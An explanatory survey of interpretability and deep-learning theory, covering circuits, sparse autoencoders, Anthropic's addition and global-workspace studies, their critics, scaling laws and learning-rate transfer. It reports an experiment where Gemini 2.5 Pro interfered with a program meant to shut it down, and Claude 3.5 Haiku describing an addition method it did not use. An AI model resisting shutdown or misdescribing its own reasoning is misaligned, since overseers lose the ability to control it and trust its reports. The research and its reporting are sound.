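A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes one that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for this prediction. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

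The team set three standards for a circuit. It should reproduce the model's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off, include everything that matters, and contain no unnecessary parts. On the first standard, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name. The circuit did less well on harder tests of whether it included everything that matters. Researchers have traced many other circuits, including induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared earlier in the text.

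Attention heads and single units are often poor building blocks for an explanation, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore let another network find better ones. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild each vector of activity, h, from a large set of learned directions, dᵢ:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. Training minimises

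‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first part is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second grows with the total strength of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers name each one by reading the text that activates it, and then test the name on new text or by changing the feature's strength. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its strength enough, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

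That is good evidence that the direction affects what the model talks about, but not that the autoencoder has found the units in which the model computes. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 with different random starting values, and large autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. If the features were the model's own parts, different autoencoders should share more of them.

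### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), combined learned features, circuits and interventions. The team trained a replacement model, which imitates part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation using millions of learned features that are easier to interpret. They then drew a graph for each prompt of which features raised or lowered the activity of others.

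One prompt was "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly answered with 95. The graph showed two parallel routes. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 fed a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 fed a feature for sums ending in 5. This route works like a memorised table of one-digit sums.

The model needs both routes to get the answer. Suppose the rough route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other route finds that the last digit is 5. The only number that fits both is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already accounts for the carry.

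The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Children learn this method at school, but the team found no sign of it in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on sums rewarded any internal method that gave the right digits, while training on people's explanations taught it to describe carrying.

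For this one sum, only the internal evidence could expose the mismatch, because carrying, the method the model stated, also gives 95. The stated method would therefore pass the behavioural check that Beger and colleagues used, which tested whether the rules that models stated matched the grids they produced.

The last-digit features were also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One was active where the model had to predict the year of a volume of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. This activity suggests that the feature represents something more general than sums written with a plus sign.

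This result calls for caution because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Haiku, and the team said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also comes from one small model answering without writing out its steps. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers may well depend on what it has written, as GPT-4 did in the cipher experiments. The result shows that a model's account of its method can be fluent, sensible and wrong, but not how often this happens.

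### A workspace for unspoken words

People are unaware of most of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the brain adjusting your posture as you read, without your noticing. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, explains how this processing differs from conscious thought. In this theory, specialised parts of the brain work separately, and a few of their results enter a shared workspace. Many other processes can then use that information, so a person can report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

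In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for something similar in Claude. They searched for activity that makes the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later on. For each layer they computed

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where ∂h_final/∂h measures how a slight change to the activity h in that layer alters the activity in the last layer. They averaged over many positions in a thousand prompts, so that the result reflects a general tendency instead of one context. This gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The team calls the method the Jacobian lens, and calls the patterns made from a few of these directions at a time the J-space.

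They then tested whether the J-space does what the theory expects of a workspace.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" inside it | In tests of this kind, the new word reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Control | Tell it to think about citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" was the strongest word in several layers |
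| Reasoning | Swap an unspoken step in a two-step question | The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5 |
| Wide use | Make the same swap under different questions, such as a country's capital, language or continent | The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while it deals with a Spanish passage | It said that the passage was in French, but carried on writing in Spanish |

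In one reasoning test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-space. The researchers measured the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

To test whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", the team compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. In another control, the team built representations of the unspoken steps by a different method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed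 the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space activity fixed.

The most surprising results concerned selectivity. A model that breaks lines at a regular width must track how many characters it has written, but this count didn't appear in the J-space while the model was continuing a passage. It did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. Replacing values in the forties with values in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't affect where it broke lines. The model seems to use one form of the count to break lines and another to answer questions about their length.

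The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because writing them down partly replaced the workspace.

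The evidence for wide use is weaker, because at normal strength the swap succeeded in only 40 per cent of trials. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens fails to find their true representation.

### Is it a workspace?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited from outside experts. The commentators include two neuroscientists who developed the brain version of global workspace theory, three philosophers and scientists from Eleos AI Research with a colleague from Rethink Priorities, and an interpretability researcher from Google DeepMind.

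Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark, though they have an interest in seeing their theory succeed. They connect it with the addition case, because people can also give false accounts of processes that never reached their workspace. They also note that loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes activity through its layers once for each token. Another difference they list is that the J-space holds about 25 active words at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items, although several of those words may belong to one idea.

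In people, information enters the workspace abruptly. A faint image either reaches awareness or doesn't, and a borderline image may reach it on one trial but not on another. When Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of this in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues gave it blends of two countries' names. In early layers the activity followed the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of abrupt entry, but still don't know whether the model's capacity limits resemble ours.

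Patrick Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims about what it means for a model to have a "workspace". The first is that the model has some representations it can report and reason with. The second is that those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. The third is that the stream links specialised modules, as the theory says it does in the brain. They think the evidence for the first claim is strong, see signs of the second, and point out that the paper hardly addresses the third. They also note that the lens can find only concepts that match single tokens, so it may undercount the concepts in the workspace.

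Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two junior colleagues tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. They found a weak effect on what the model reported and had moderate success when they instructed it to hold something in mind. Their tests of planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to their own mistakes or to the weaker model. The results on two-step questions were ambiguous, because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the unspoken step. Nanda is still convinced that the model stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives a rough view of it.

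The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. He objects that the team defined the J-space by its effect on what the model says, then presented its effects on reports and reasoning as discoveries. If being conscious of something just means being able to report it, no experiment could separate the two, so the theory is unfalsifiable. He also points to an outside analysis of open models that did not find the paper's sharp division into early, workspace and output layers. Hoel grants that this analysis is preliminary and not an exact replication, and in the original paper, the team reports that the transition is more gradual in some models.

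Hoel's charge of circularity applies well to the tests of report, which Gurnee and colleagues expected to work to some degree. It applies less well to selectivity. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space while the model continued the Spanish passage. Its direction was chosen for its influence on the output and could easily have changed the continuation too, but it did not. Hoel's argument is strongest against anyone who uses the paper to argue that Claude is conscious. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences, and its findings about how the model handles two-step questions would hold even if global workspace theory were wrong about people.

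### A chip that everyone already understands

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system whose workings were fully known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. It has about 3,500 transistors, and they could record every one while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

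They removed the transistors one at a time. Many removals had no effect and many stopped the chip completely, but some prevented one game, such as Donkey Kong, from starting while the other games still ran. The transistors in this last group perform basic operations that happen to matter for the first moments of one game, but a neuroscientist with similar data from a brain might conclude that they were specific to that game. The researchers also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them serves to represent brightness.

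Jonas and Kording had complete data and perfect control, but their methods still did not reveal the chip's design, with its registers and its unit for arithmetic. Interpretability researchers have the same advantages with a language model and could be misled in the same way. A head whose removal spoils one task may do something much more general, and a feature that responds to bridges may have another role. The study is a weaker objection to research that compares closely matched inputs, because changing "spider" to "ant" tests one step in one computation, whereas running Donkey Kong involves millions of operations.

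Andrew Lampinen and his colleagues trained small networks to compute two things from the same input, one simple and one complicated. The networks learned both equally well, but the simple one accounted for far more of the variation in their activity. Lampinen explains in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* that standard methods of analysis, including the training of sparse autoencoders, treat stronger signals as more important. Suppose the simple result accounts for 90 per cent of the variation and the complicated one for 2 per cent. A summary that captures 95 per cent could omit the complicated result, even though half the network's output depends on it. Similarly, in Claude, a large model, the J-space carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation of a typical concept, but most of the effect on what the model reported.

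Simplified copies of a network can also mislead by generalizing differently from the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on strings of nested brackets, then replaced part of each one's attention mechanism with something simpler. The copies behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of string but diverged on strings with deeper nesting. There, the originals often still gave the right answer when the copies failed, so anyone who studied only the copy would have underestimated the network. This is a particular concern for explanations based on replacement models, such as the account of how Haiku adds.

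### Too many explanations that fit

More than one explanation may pass every test. For example, suppose a network receives two signals, A and B, and answers "yes" when exactly one of them is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It could also check for A without B and for B without A, and answer "yes" if it finds either. Both procedures give the same answer for all four possible inputs.

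Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on problems of this kind, small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit in several places. The usual tests therefore did not narrow the explanations down to one. Larger networks may have more constraints or more competing explanations, and nobody can check every possible circuit in them.

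Researchers can narrow the choice by pairing each variable in a proposed algorithm with some part of the network's activity. They change the variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and count how often the two outputs agree. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved, under fairly general assumptions, that any network passes this test for any algorithm if the pairing is flexible enough. They also reached 100 per cent agreement between an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task and language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

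A random network is a useful control here for the same reason that random labels are useful for testing a probe. If the method finds the algorithm in a network that has learned nothing, the algorithm must have come from the method. Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only simple, linear pairings. This assumes that models store concepts linearly, which seems true of many concepts but may not be true of all.

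Finding the best circuit can also take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each may be in the circuit or out of it, so there are

2¹⁴⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁴³

candidates. Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that there is no general shortcut for many versions of the search, such as finding the smallest circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour, unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are false. Several versions remain hard even if an approximate answer will do. These are results about the worst case, so trained networks may be easier to analyse than the theorems suggest. Adolfi and colleagues also identify less demanding kinds of circuit that can be found quickly. Still, a researcher who finds one good circuit in a large model usually cannot know that it is the smallest or the only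 one.

### How to tell a good explanation

Defenders of this research reply first that experiments on networks are far easier and more exact than experiments on brains. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping J-space contents as "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". Nanda reports that computing a rough Jacobian lens for a model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight processors. A researcher can run the same model on the same input thousands of times, changing something different each time, which makes it practical to test many rival explanations. This doesn't by itself answer Jonas and Kording's objection, because they could run their experiments that way too.

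It also lets researchers test a method on a system whose workings they already know, as Jonas and Kording did with their chip. InterpBench contains small transformers with known algorithms built into them, so researchers can check whether a method recovers those algorithms.

Another test is to predict what the model will do with new inputs. Two explanations that fit all the old data may disagree about an untested case. If they never disagree, the choice between them may not matter in practice. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation need not be unique if it supports good predictions and successful interventions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) turns prediction into a competition. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must say whether the model will still succeed when the organisers alter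 the problem, for example by changing the numbers.

The first results are modest. On a sample of problems where guessing would be right half the time, a probe that read the model's activity at the end of the question was right about 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's internal signs of confidence was right about 69 per cent of the time. The probe beat chance by about as much as its accuracy varied between parts of the sample. Both methods are baselines for entrants to beat, and neither tries to explain how the model solved the problem. A team that explained the mechanism and could then predict which changes would break it would have much better evidence than a team whose circuit only fits the original problem.

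Partial explanations can also be useful. The account of Haiku's addition leaves out most of the network, but it was enough to show that the model's own description of how it adds was wrong. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But relying on a partial explanation is risky outside the conditions in which people tested it, as Friedman and Lampinen's work on brackets showed.

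### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It would start from practical problems in AI safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for a real goal. For example, researchers might train a model to hide a secret and see which methods help an investigator find it. The team also proposed trying the simplest method first, even if that meant reading the model's written reasoning or just asking it questions.

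Disappointing results had helped bring this about. In March 2025 the team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. A few months later, two of its members examined an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered with a program that was about to shut it down, behaviour some people had read as a drive for self-preservation. The researchers did not need to look inside the network to test this reading. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task, and when they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it complied.

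Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal within days, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that an understanding of mechanisms is more likely to hold in new situations, and that researchers can measure progress towards it by testing how well their circuits account for a model's behaviour. His own team had made progress in November 2025, when it trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. But such networks need far more computing power to train and run, so the method does not yet explain the models that people use. Other researchers hope to learn what to look for from a mathematical theory of training, such as learning mechanics.

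Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six directions in the field. The two are less opposed than their names suggest. In his commentary on the workspace paper, Nanda found the evidence for a working memory more interesting than the lens. He plans to use the lens on Gemini to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, but he expects many false alarms and would want other evidence before believing any explanation. He and Gao disagree about how much understanding researchers will need. Researchers can use proxy tasks to learn which methods work on problems they already know how to set. The results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test for, and Gao expects a fuller understanding to be worth the effort in those cases.

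## Mathematical theories of learning

Anthropic's researchers found two routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but their graph doesn't show why training produced them or whether another network would learn them. Mathematicians study such questions using networks and data simple enough to analyse. Some ask what a network of a given design can compute if its weights can be set to any values. Others try to predict how well a trained network will do on new examples, or how its abilities develop during training. These are separate problems, because a network may be able to carry out a rule that it never learns in training.

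### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take more steps on a harder question unless it generates intermediate text. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal about the limits this imposes. The theorem assumes that the number of digits used for each number inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Under this assumption, a circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple gates can compute anything the transformer can compute in one pass.

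Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that this class of problems, called TC⁰, excludes some tasks that look easy, such as working out where five cups end up after a long series of swaps. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can do that task at every length without writing out intermediate steps. Other theorems show that a transformer that does write out steps can, given enough of them, compute anything a computer can. All these results concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large model might still handle every series of swaps short enough to test in practice.

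Gaitonde's team added a result about memory, using an artificial language whose statistics they could calculate exactly. A program draws a tree, gives the top node a random colour, and gives every node below it a random colour different from its parent's. The text is the bottom row of colours. In one experiment, the trees had three colours, four children per node and six levels below the top, so each text was 4⁶ = 4,096 symbols long.

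The bottom row often reveals the hidden colours above it. If a node has a red child and a blue child, it must be green. If the same reasoning makes one of its siblings red and another blue, no colour is left for their parent, and no tree could have produced the text. The team proved that when nodes have enough children relative to the number of colours, a model with access to only a limited stretch of recent text will, with high probability, write an impossible text. They compare this to a program in which each function compiles but the whole does not. To avoid this, a model without notes needs access to a stretch of text proportional to the full length, while a model with notes needs a memory that grows only as the logarithm of the length, which is enough to record the hidden colour at each level above the current position (six levels for a text of 4,096 symbols).

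The proof replaces the transformer with an ideal predictor that has a limited view. The team checked this substitution by training transformers on the language, and the transformers' performance closely matched the predictions. This finding gives a reason why written working can replace a long memory. It doesn't give an estimate of how much working a model of English needs, because ordinary prose doesn't come from a colouring program.

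Training may fail to find a solution that a network can represent. Suppose a network sees long rows of switches and must report whether an odd number of certain switches are on. It doesn't know which switches count, and some of the answers it learns from are wrong. A small network can represent the rule, but researchers believe that no efficient method can find it from such examples. If the examples also include a few lines of intermediate steps, language models can learn the rule.

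### Predicting the error on new examples

Classical learning theory looks for guarantees that hold whatever the data are like. Suppose training can choose among M different functions and uses n examples. With high probability, the error rate on new examples exceeds the error rate on the training examples by at most about

√(ln M / 2n).

A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each can have up to 2 to the power of 1.6 billion different settings. With a million training examples, the formula gives a limit of about 24, or 2,400 percentage points, on how much the error rate can rise from the training data to new data. An error rate can't rise by more than 100 points, so the guarantee holds but is useless. Theorists have found tighter bounds, but networks still do better on new data than the classical approaches can explain.

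Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, prefer accurate predictions of what usually happens to guarantees about the worst that could happen. One of their examples starts from a simplified network. If training moves the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output for an input x is close to

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

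where ∇f measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. This expression is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x. If the network then learns in small steps to reduce its squared error, the result is equivalent to kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts a new case from its similarity to old ones. The network's design determines what counts as similar. From this and the statistics of the data, theorists can calculate the average error on new examples, and their figures match experiments.

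The theory assumes that the weights barely move. In this "lazy" regime, a network's internal activity hardly changes during training, so it learns no new features of the data. Real networks do learn features, and they often need fewer examples than the theory predicts.

### Why abilities can arrive one at a time

The best-understood account of training itself concerns deep linear networks, which have many layers but only multiply and add. Suppose one part of a task is to multiply the input by a strength s, and the network does this with two weights, u and v. Its current strength is a = uv, and its loss is ½(s − a)². If the two weights start out equal and training proceeds in very small steps, then

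da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Suppose a network has to learn two such parts, with strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The stronger part is half learned at time 1.04, when the weaker part has reached less than 1 per cent of its final strength. The weaker part is half learned at time 3.45.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a deep linear network's training splits into separate equations, one for each pattern in the data, provided that the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with those patterns. The network learns the strongest patterns first. It can learn only linear relations, however many layers it has, but ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. In Saxe's networks, the same small adjustments produce both a long period without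 visible progress and the sudden improvement that follows. This matters to psychologists because such an improvement can look as if the learner has acquired a new rule.

### A physics of training

Simon and his 13 co-authors argue that results like these are the beginnings of a science, which they call learning mechanics. Just as forces move bodies through space, the loss pushes a network's weights through the space of possible settings during training. The researchers point out that they know the equations for this process exactly and can measure every weight at every step, but its complexity makes it hard to understand.

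They offer five lines of evidence, and compare each with something in physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases can be solved exactly | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Networks become simpler in certain limits | Networks of infinite width | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Some overall measurements follow simple laws | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
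| The settings that engineers choose can be understood separately | Learning rates that carry over to wider networks | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow will be turbulent |
| Very different systems behave alike | Similar representations in different networks | Different materials that behave alike near a phase change |

The third line includes a law that theorists have partly explained. If the loss is shaped like a valley with curvature λ, each training step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, the network therefore overshoots the bottom by more each time. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in networks trained on all their data at every step, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it would settle near 200. Later work showed that overshooting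 pushes the network towards regions of lower curvature. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

The fifth line is less secure. A 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues found that the apparent convergence of large models depends crucially on how researchers measure the similarity between two networks' representations.

The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers describe what they find in trained networks, much as biologists describe organisms, while learning mechanics would derive general quantities from first principles. The comparison with physics is so far mostly a hope, because nobody can derive the scaling laws the way physicists derive Kepler's laws from Newton's.

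### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of a language model falls smoothly as the model gets larger, trains on more text or uses more computing power. If N is the number of weights, and the model has enough text and computing power, the law has the form

L(N) = c × N^−α,

where c and α are constants that researchers estimate from measurements. Taking logarithms gives

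log L = log c − α log N,

which is a straight line. A company can therefore measure the loss of several small models, draw the line and read off the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

Suppose α is 0.08 and a model with 100 million weights has a loss of 3.0. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.08, or about 0.83.

| Weights | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
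|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 2.08 | 13% |
| 100 billion | 1.73 | 18% |

The gains are dependable, but with this exponent, halving the loss takes a model nearly 5,800 times as large. The formula must also fail eventually, because it allows the loss to approach zero, and no model can predict with certainty what a person will write next. Researchers often add a constant to account for this unavoidable uncertainty.

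Systems with billions of weights follow this surprisingly simple rule, but researchers found it by measurement rather than deriving it from theory. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations. Some trace the exponent to the structure of the data, for example to tasks made up of many parts, a few common and most rare. Others suggest that the network's design and training method also affect it. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponent from a realistic dataset and network design.

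### A learning rate that carries over

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training is needlessly slow if the rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high. The best value usually changes with the network's width (the number of units in each layer), so a value that suits a small model can make a large one train badly.

A rough calculation shows why a wider layer may need a smaller learning rate. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. Suppose each signal has a size of about 1, and one training step changes every incoming weight by 0.001, in directions that reinforce one another. With 256 incoming signals, the unit's activity changes by about 0.256. With 4,096 signals, the same step changes it by about 4.1, which may be far too much. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to about 0.256.

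Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others worked out the general rule. They write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c,

so that η₀ doesn't depend on the width and c says how to correct for it. In the calculation above, c is −1. They then asked which corrections keep training both stable and useful as the width grows without limit. The sensible choices lead to one of two outcomes: either the network's features freeze, as in the lazy regime, or they continue to develop. The choice that lets features develop is called the maximal update parameterisation. Under it, each step has about the same effect on a unit's activity at every width, and the best η₀ stays nearly constant. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with transformers of different widths. Under the usual scheme, by contrast, the best learning rate fell as the networks grew wider.

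This saves money because engineers can search for η₀ on a narrow network. Most of a transformer's weights are in layers whose size grows with the square of the width. A network 16 times narrower has about 1/256 as many of these weights, and training it on the same text costs roughly 1/256 as much. Ten trial runs on the narrow network would therefore cost about 4 per cent of one full-sized run.

Learning-rate transfer is better evidence for learning mechanics than scaling laws are, because theorists derived the rule before experiments confirmed it. However, the derivation assumes infinite width, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the best learning rate stabilises at the finite widths used in practice.

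### Is a theory possible, or needed?

Simon and colleagues answer five objections to their programme. The most obvious is that able people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. They reply that large networks have only recently given theorists interesting behaviour to explain, that the field has grown, and that most sciences took decades to develop. These reasons could explain why a theory is late, but researchers could give them even if there were no theory to find. The paper's list of open problems is a better response, because the team expects a theory of learning mechanics to solve them within the next decade, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong. One of the problems is to predict scaling exponents in advance.

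Another objection is that theorists understand only toy systems, while language models are far more complicated. The paper concedes that a full account of language models will take a long time, but argues that partial theories are already useful. Learning-rate transfer supports this argument. Scaling laws, which the paper also cites, are weaker support because engineers were using them before anyone could explain them. A theory can also be useful to engineers without showing what a model has learned. The rule for learning rates, for example, is the same whether the training text is English, computer code or scrambled English.

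Some critics say that researchers need a theory of data, not of networks. Simon's team says they need both. This is a significant concession, because no method can learn from completely arbitrary data. A network's success must therefore depend on some structure in its training text. McCoy and colleagues made predictions about GPT-4 from rough estimates of which sentences and tasks are common, without a theory of how its weights changed during training. They could not have derived those predictions from a learning mechanics that treated data as random numbers.

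The remaining practical objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. The paper replies that theory is useful now, that expert humans will probably stay involved, and that people will need to understand AI systems in order to oversee them. The second reply is a forecast, and the paper gives little evidence for it. The third is stronger, but it is a reason to have a theory that people can understand, whether people or AI systems work it out.

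### What a loss curve leaves out

A theory could predict the loss perfectly and still reveal nothing about what a model represents, which is the most serious objection for anyone who wants to understand language models. The loss is an average over all the text, so what a network learns about rare phrases barely affects it. Suppose that phrases like "a beautiful five days" account for one token in a million, and that a network's loss on those tokens falls from 8 to 2 once it has learned the construction. Its average loss falls by only 0.000006. No one could see this on a scaling curve, yet Misra and Mahowald's experiment tested exactly whether networks learn that construction, and from what evidence.

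Two networks can reduce their loss in different ways. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the learner's output by a large number, its loss fell although its weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by a small number, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. Someone who watched only the loss would have missed that only the learner with the small multiplier had found the structure of the problem.

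But the same experiment counts against the strongest form of the objection, because theorists predicted the difference. Learning mechanics covers more than loss curves, and some of its results, such as neural collapse, describe representations directly. When a network is trained for long enough on sorting pictures into classes, its internal activity for each class shrinks towards a single point, and the points end up equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Theorists have explained this arrangement using the loss function and a mild penalty on large weights.

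This is a result about representation, but the shape is the same whatever the classes are, so it can't explain which features of a picture make the network call it a cat. The paper acknowledges this limit and describes learning mechanics as "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". It places interpretability between learning mechanics and what it calls the psychology of models, and compares the three to Marr's levels. The comparison is loose, because Marr's levels describe a system that already works, whereas learning mechanics is mainly about how training produces one.

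Simon's team hopes to close the gap by working with interpretability researchers, who often have to assume that models store concepts linearly. If theorists could derive from the training process when this assumption holds, interpretability researchers would know when they can rely on it. This is still an open problem.

Both interpretability and theory have helped explain how small networks learn modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. Researchers who examined the inside of these networks found that the networks represent numbers as waves, which suit this arithmetic. Theorists have since analysed simplified cases to explain why training produces waves. They could do this because they knew the exact structure of the task, whereas nobody knows the structure of English text that precisely.

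### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Some cognitive scientists have used mathematics to argue that learning from data cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build such a mind by machine learning. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program must exist that behaves as people do. They also let her collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The only limit on her program is that it must fit in K bits of memory.

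They then set a very low standard for success. If s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in s, her program A must satisfy

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as situations get more complex. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the margin is 1/n, then for situations of 100 bits, a program that is right 51 per cent of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of producing such a program.

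The proof works by contradiction, using a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The task is to decide, from examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, whether some short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on Hirahara's examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible under the usual assumptions of computer science. The paper concludes that no fast method exists, and that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that will mislead researchers who use it to study the mind. It extends this conclusion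 to models of single capacities such as language or reasoning.

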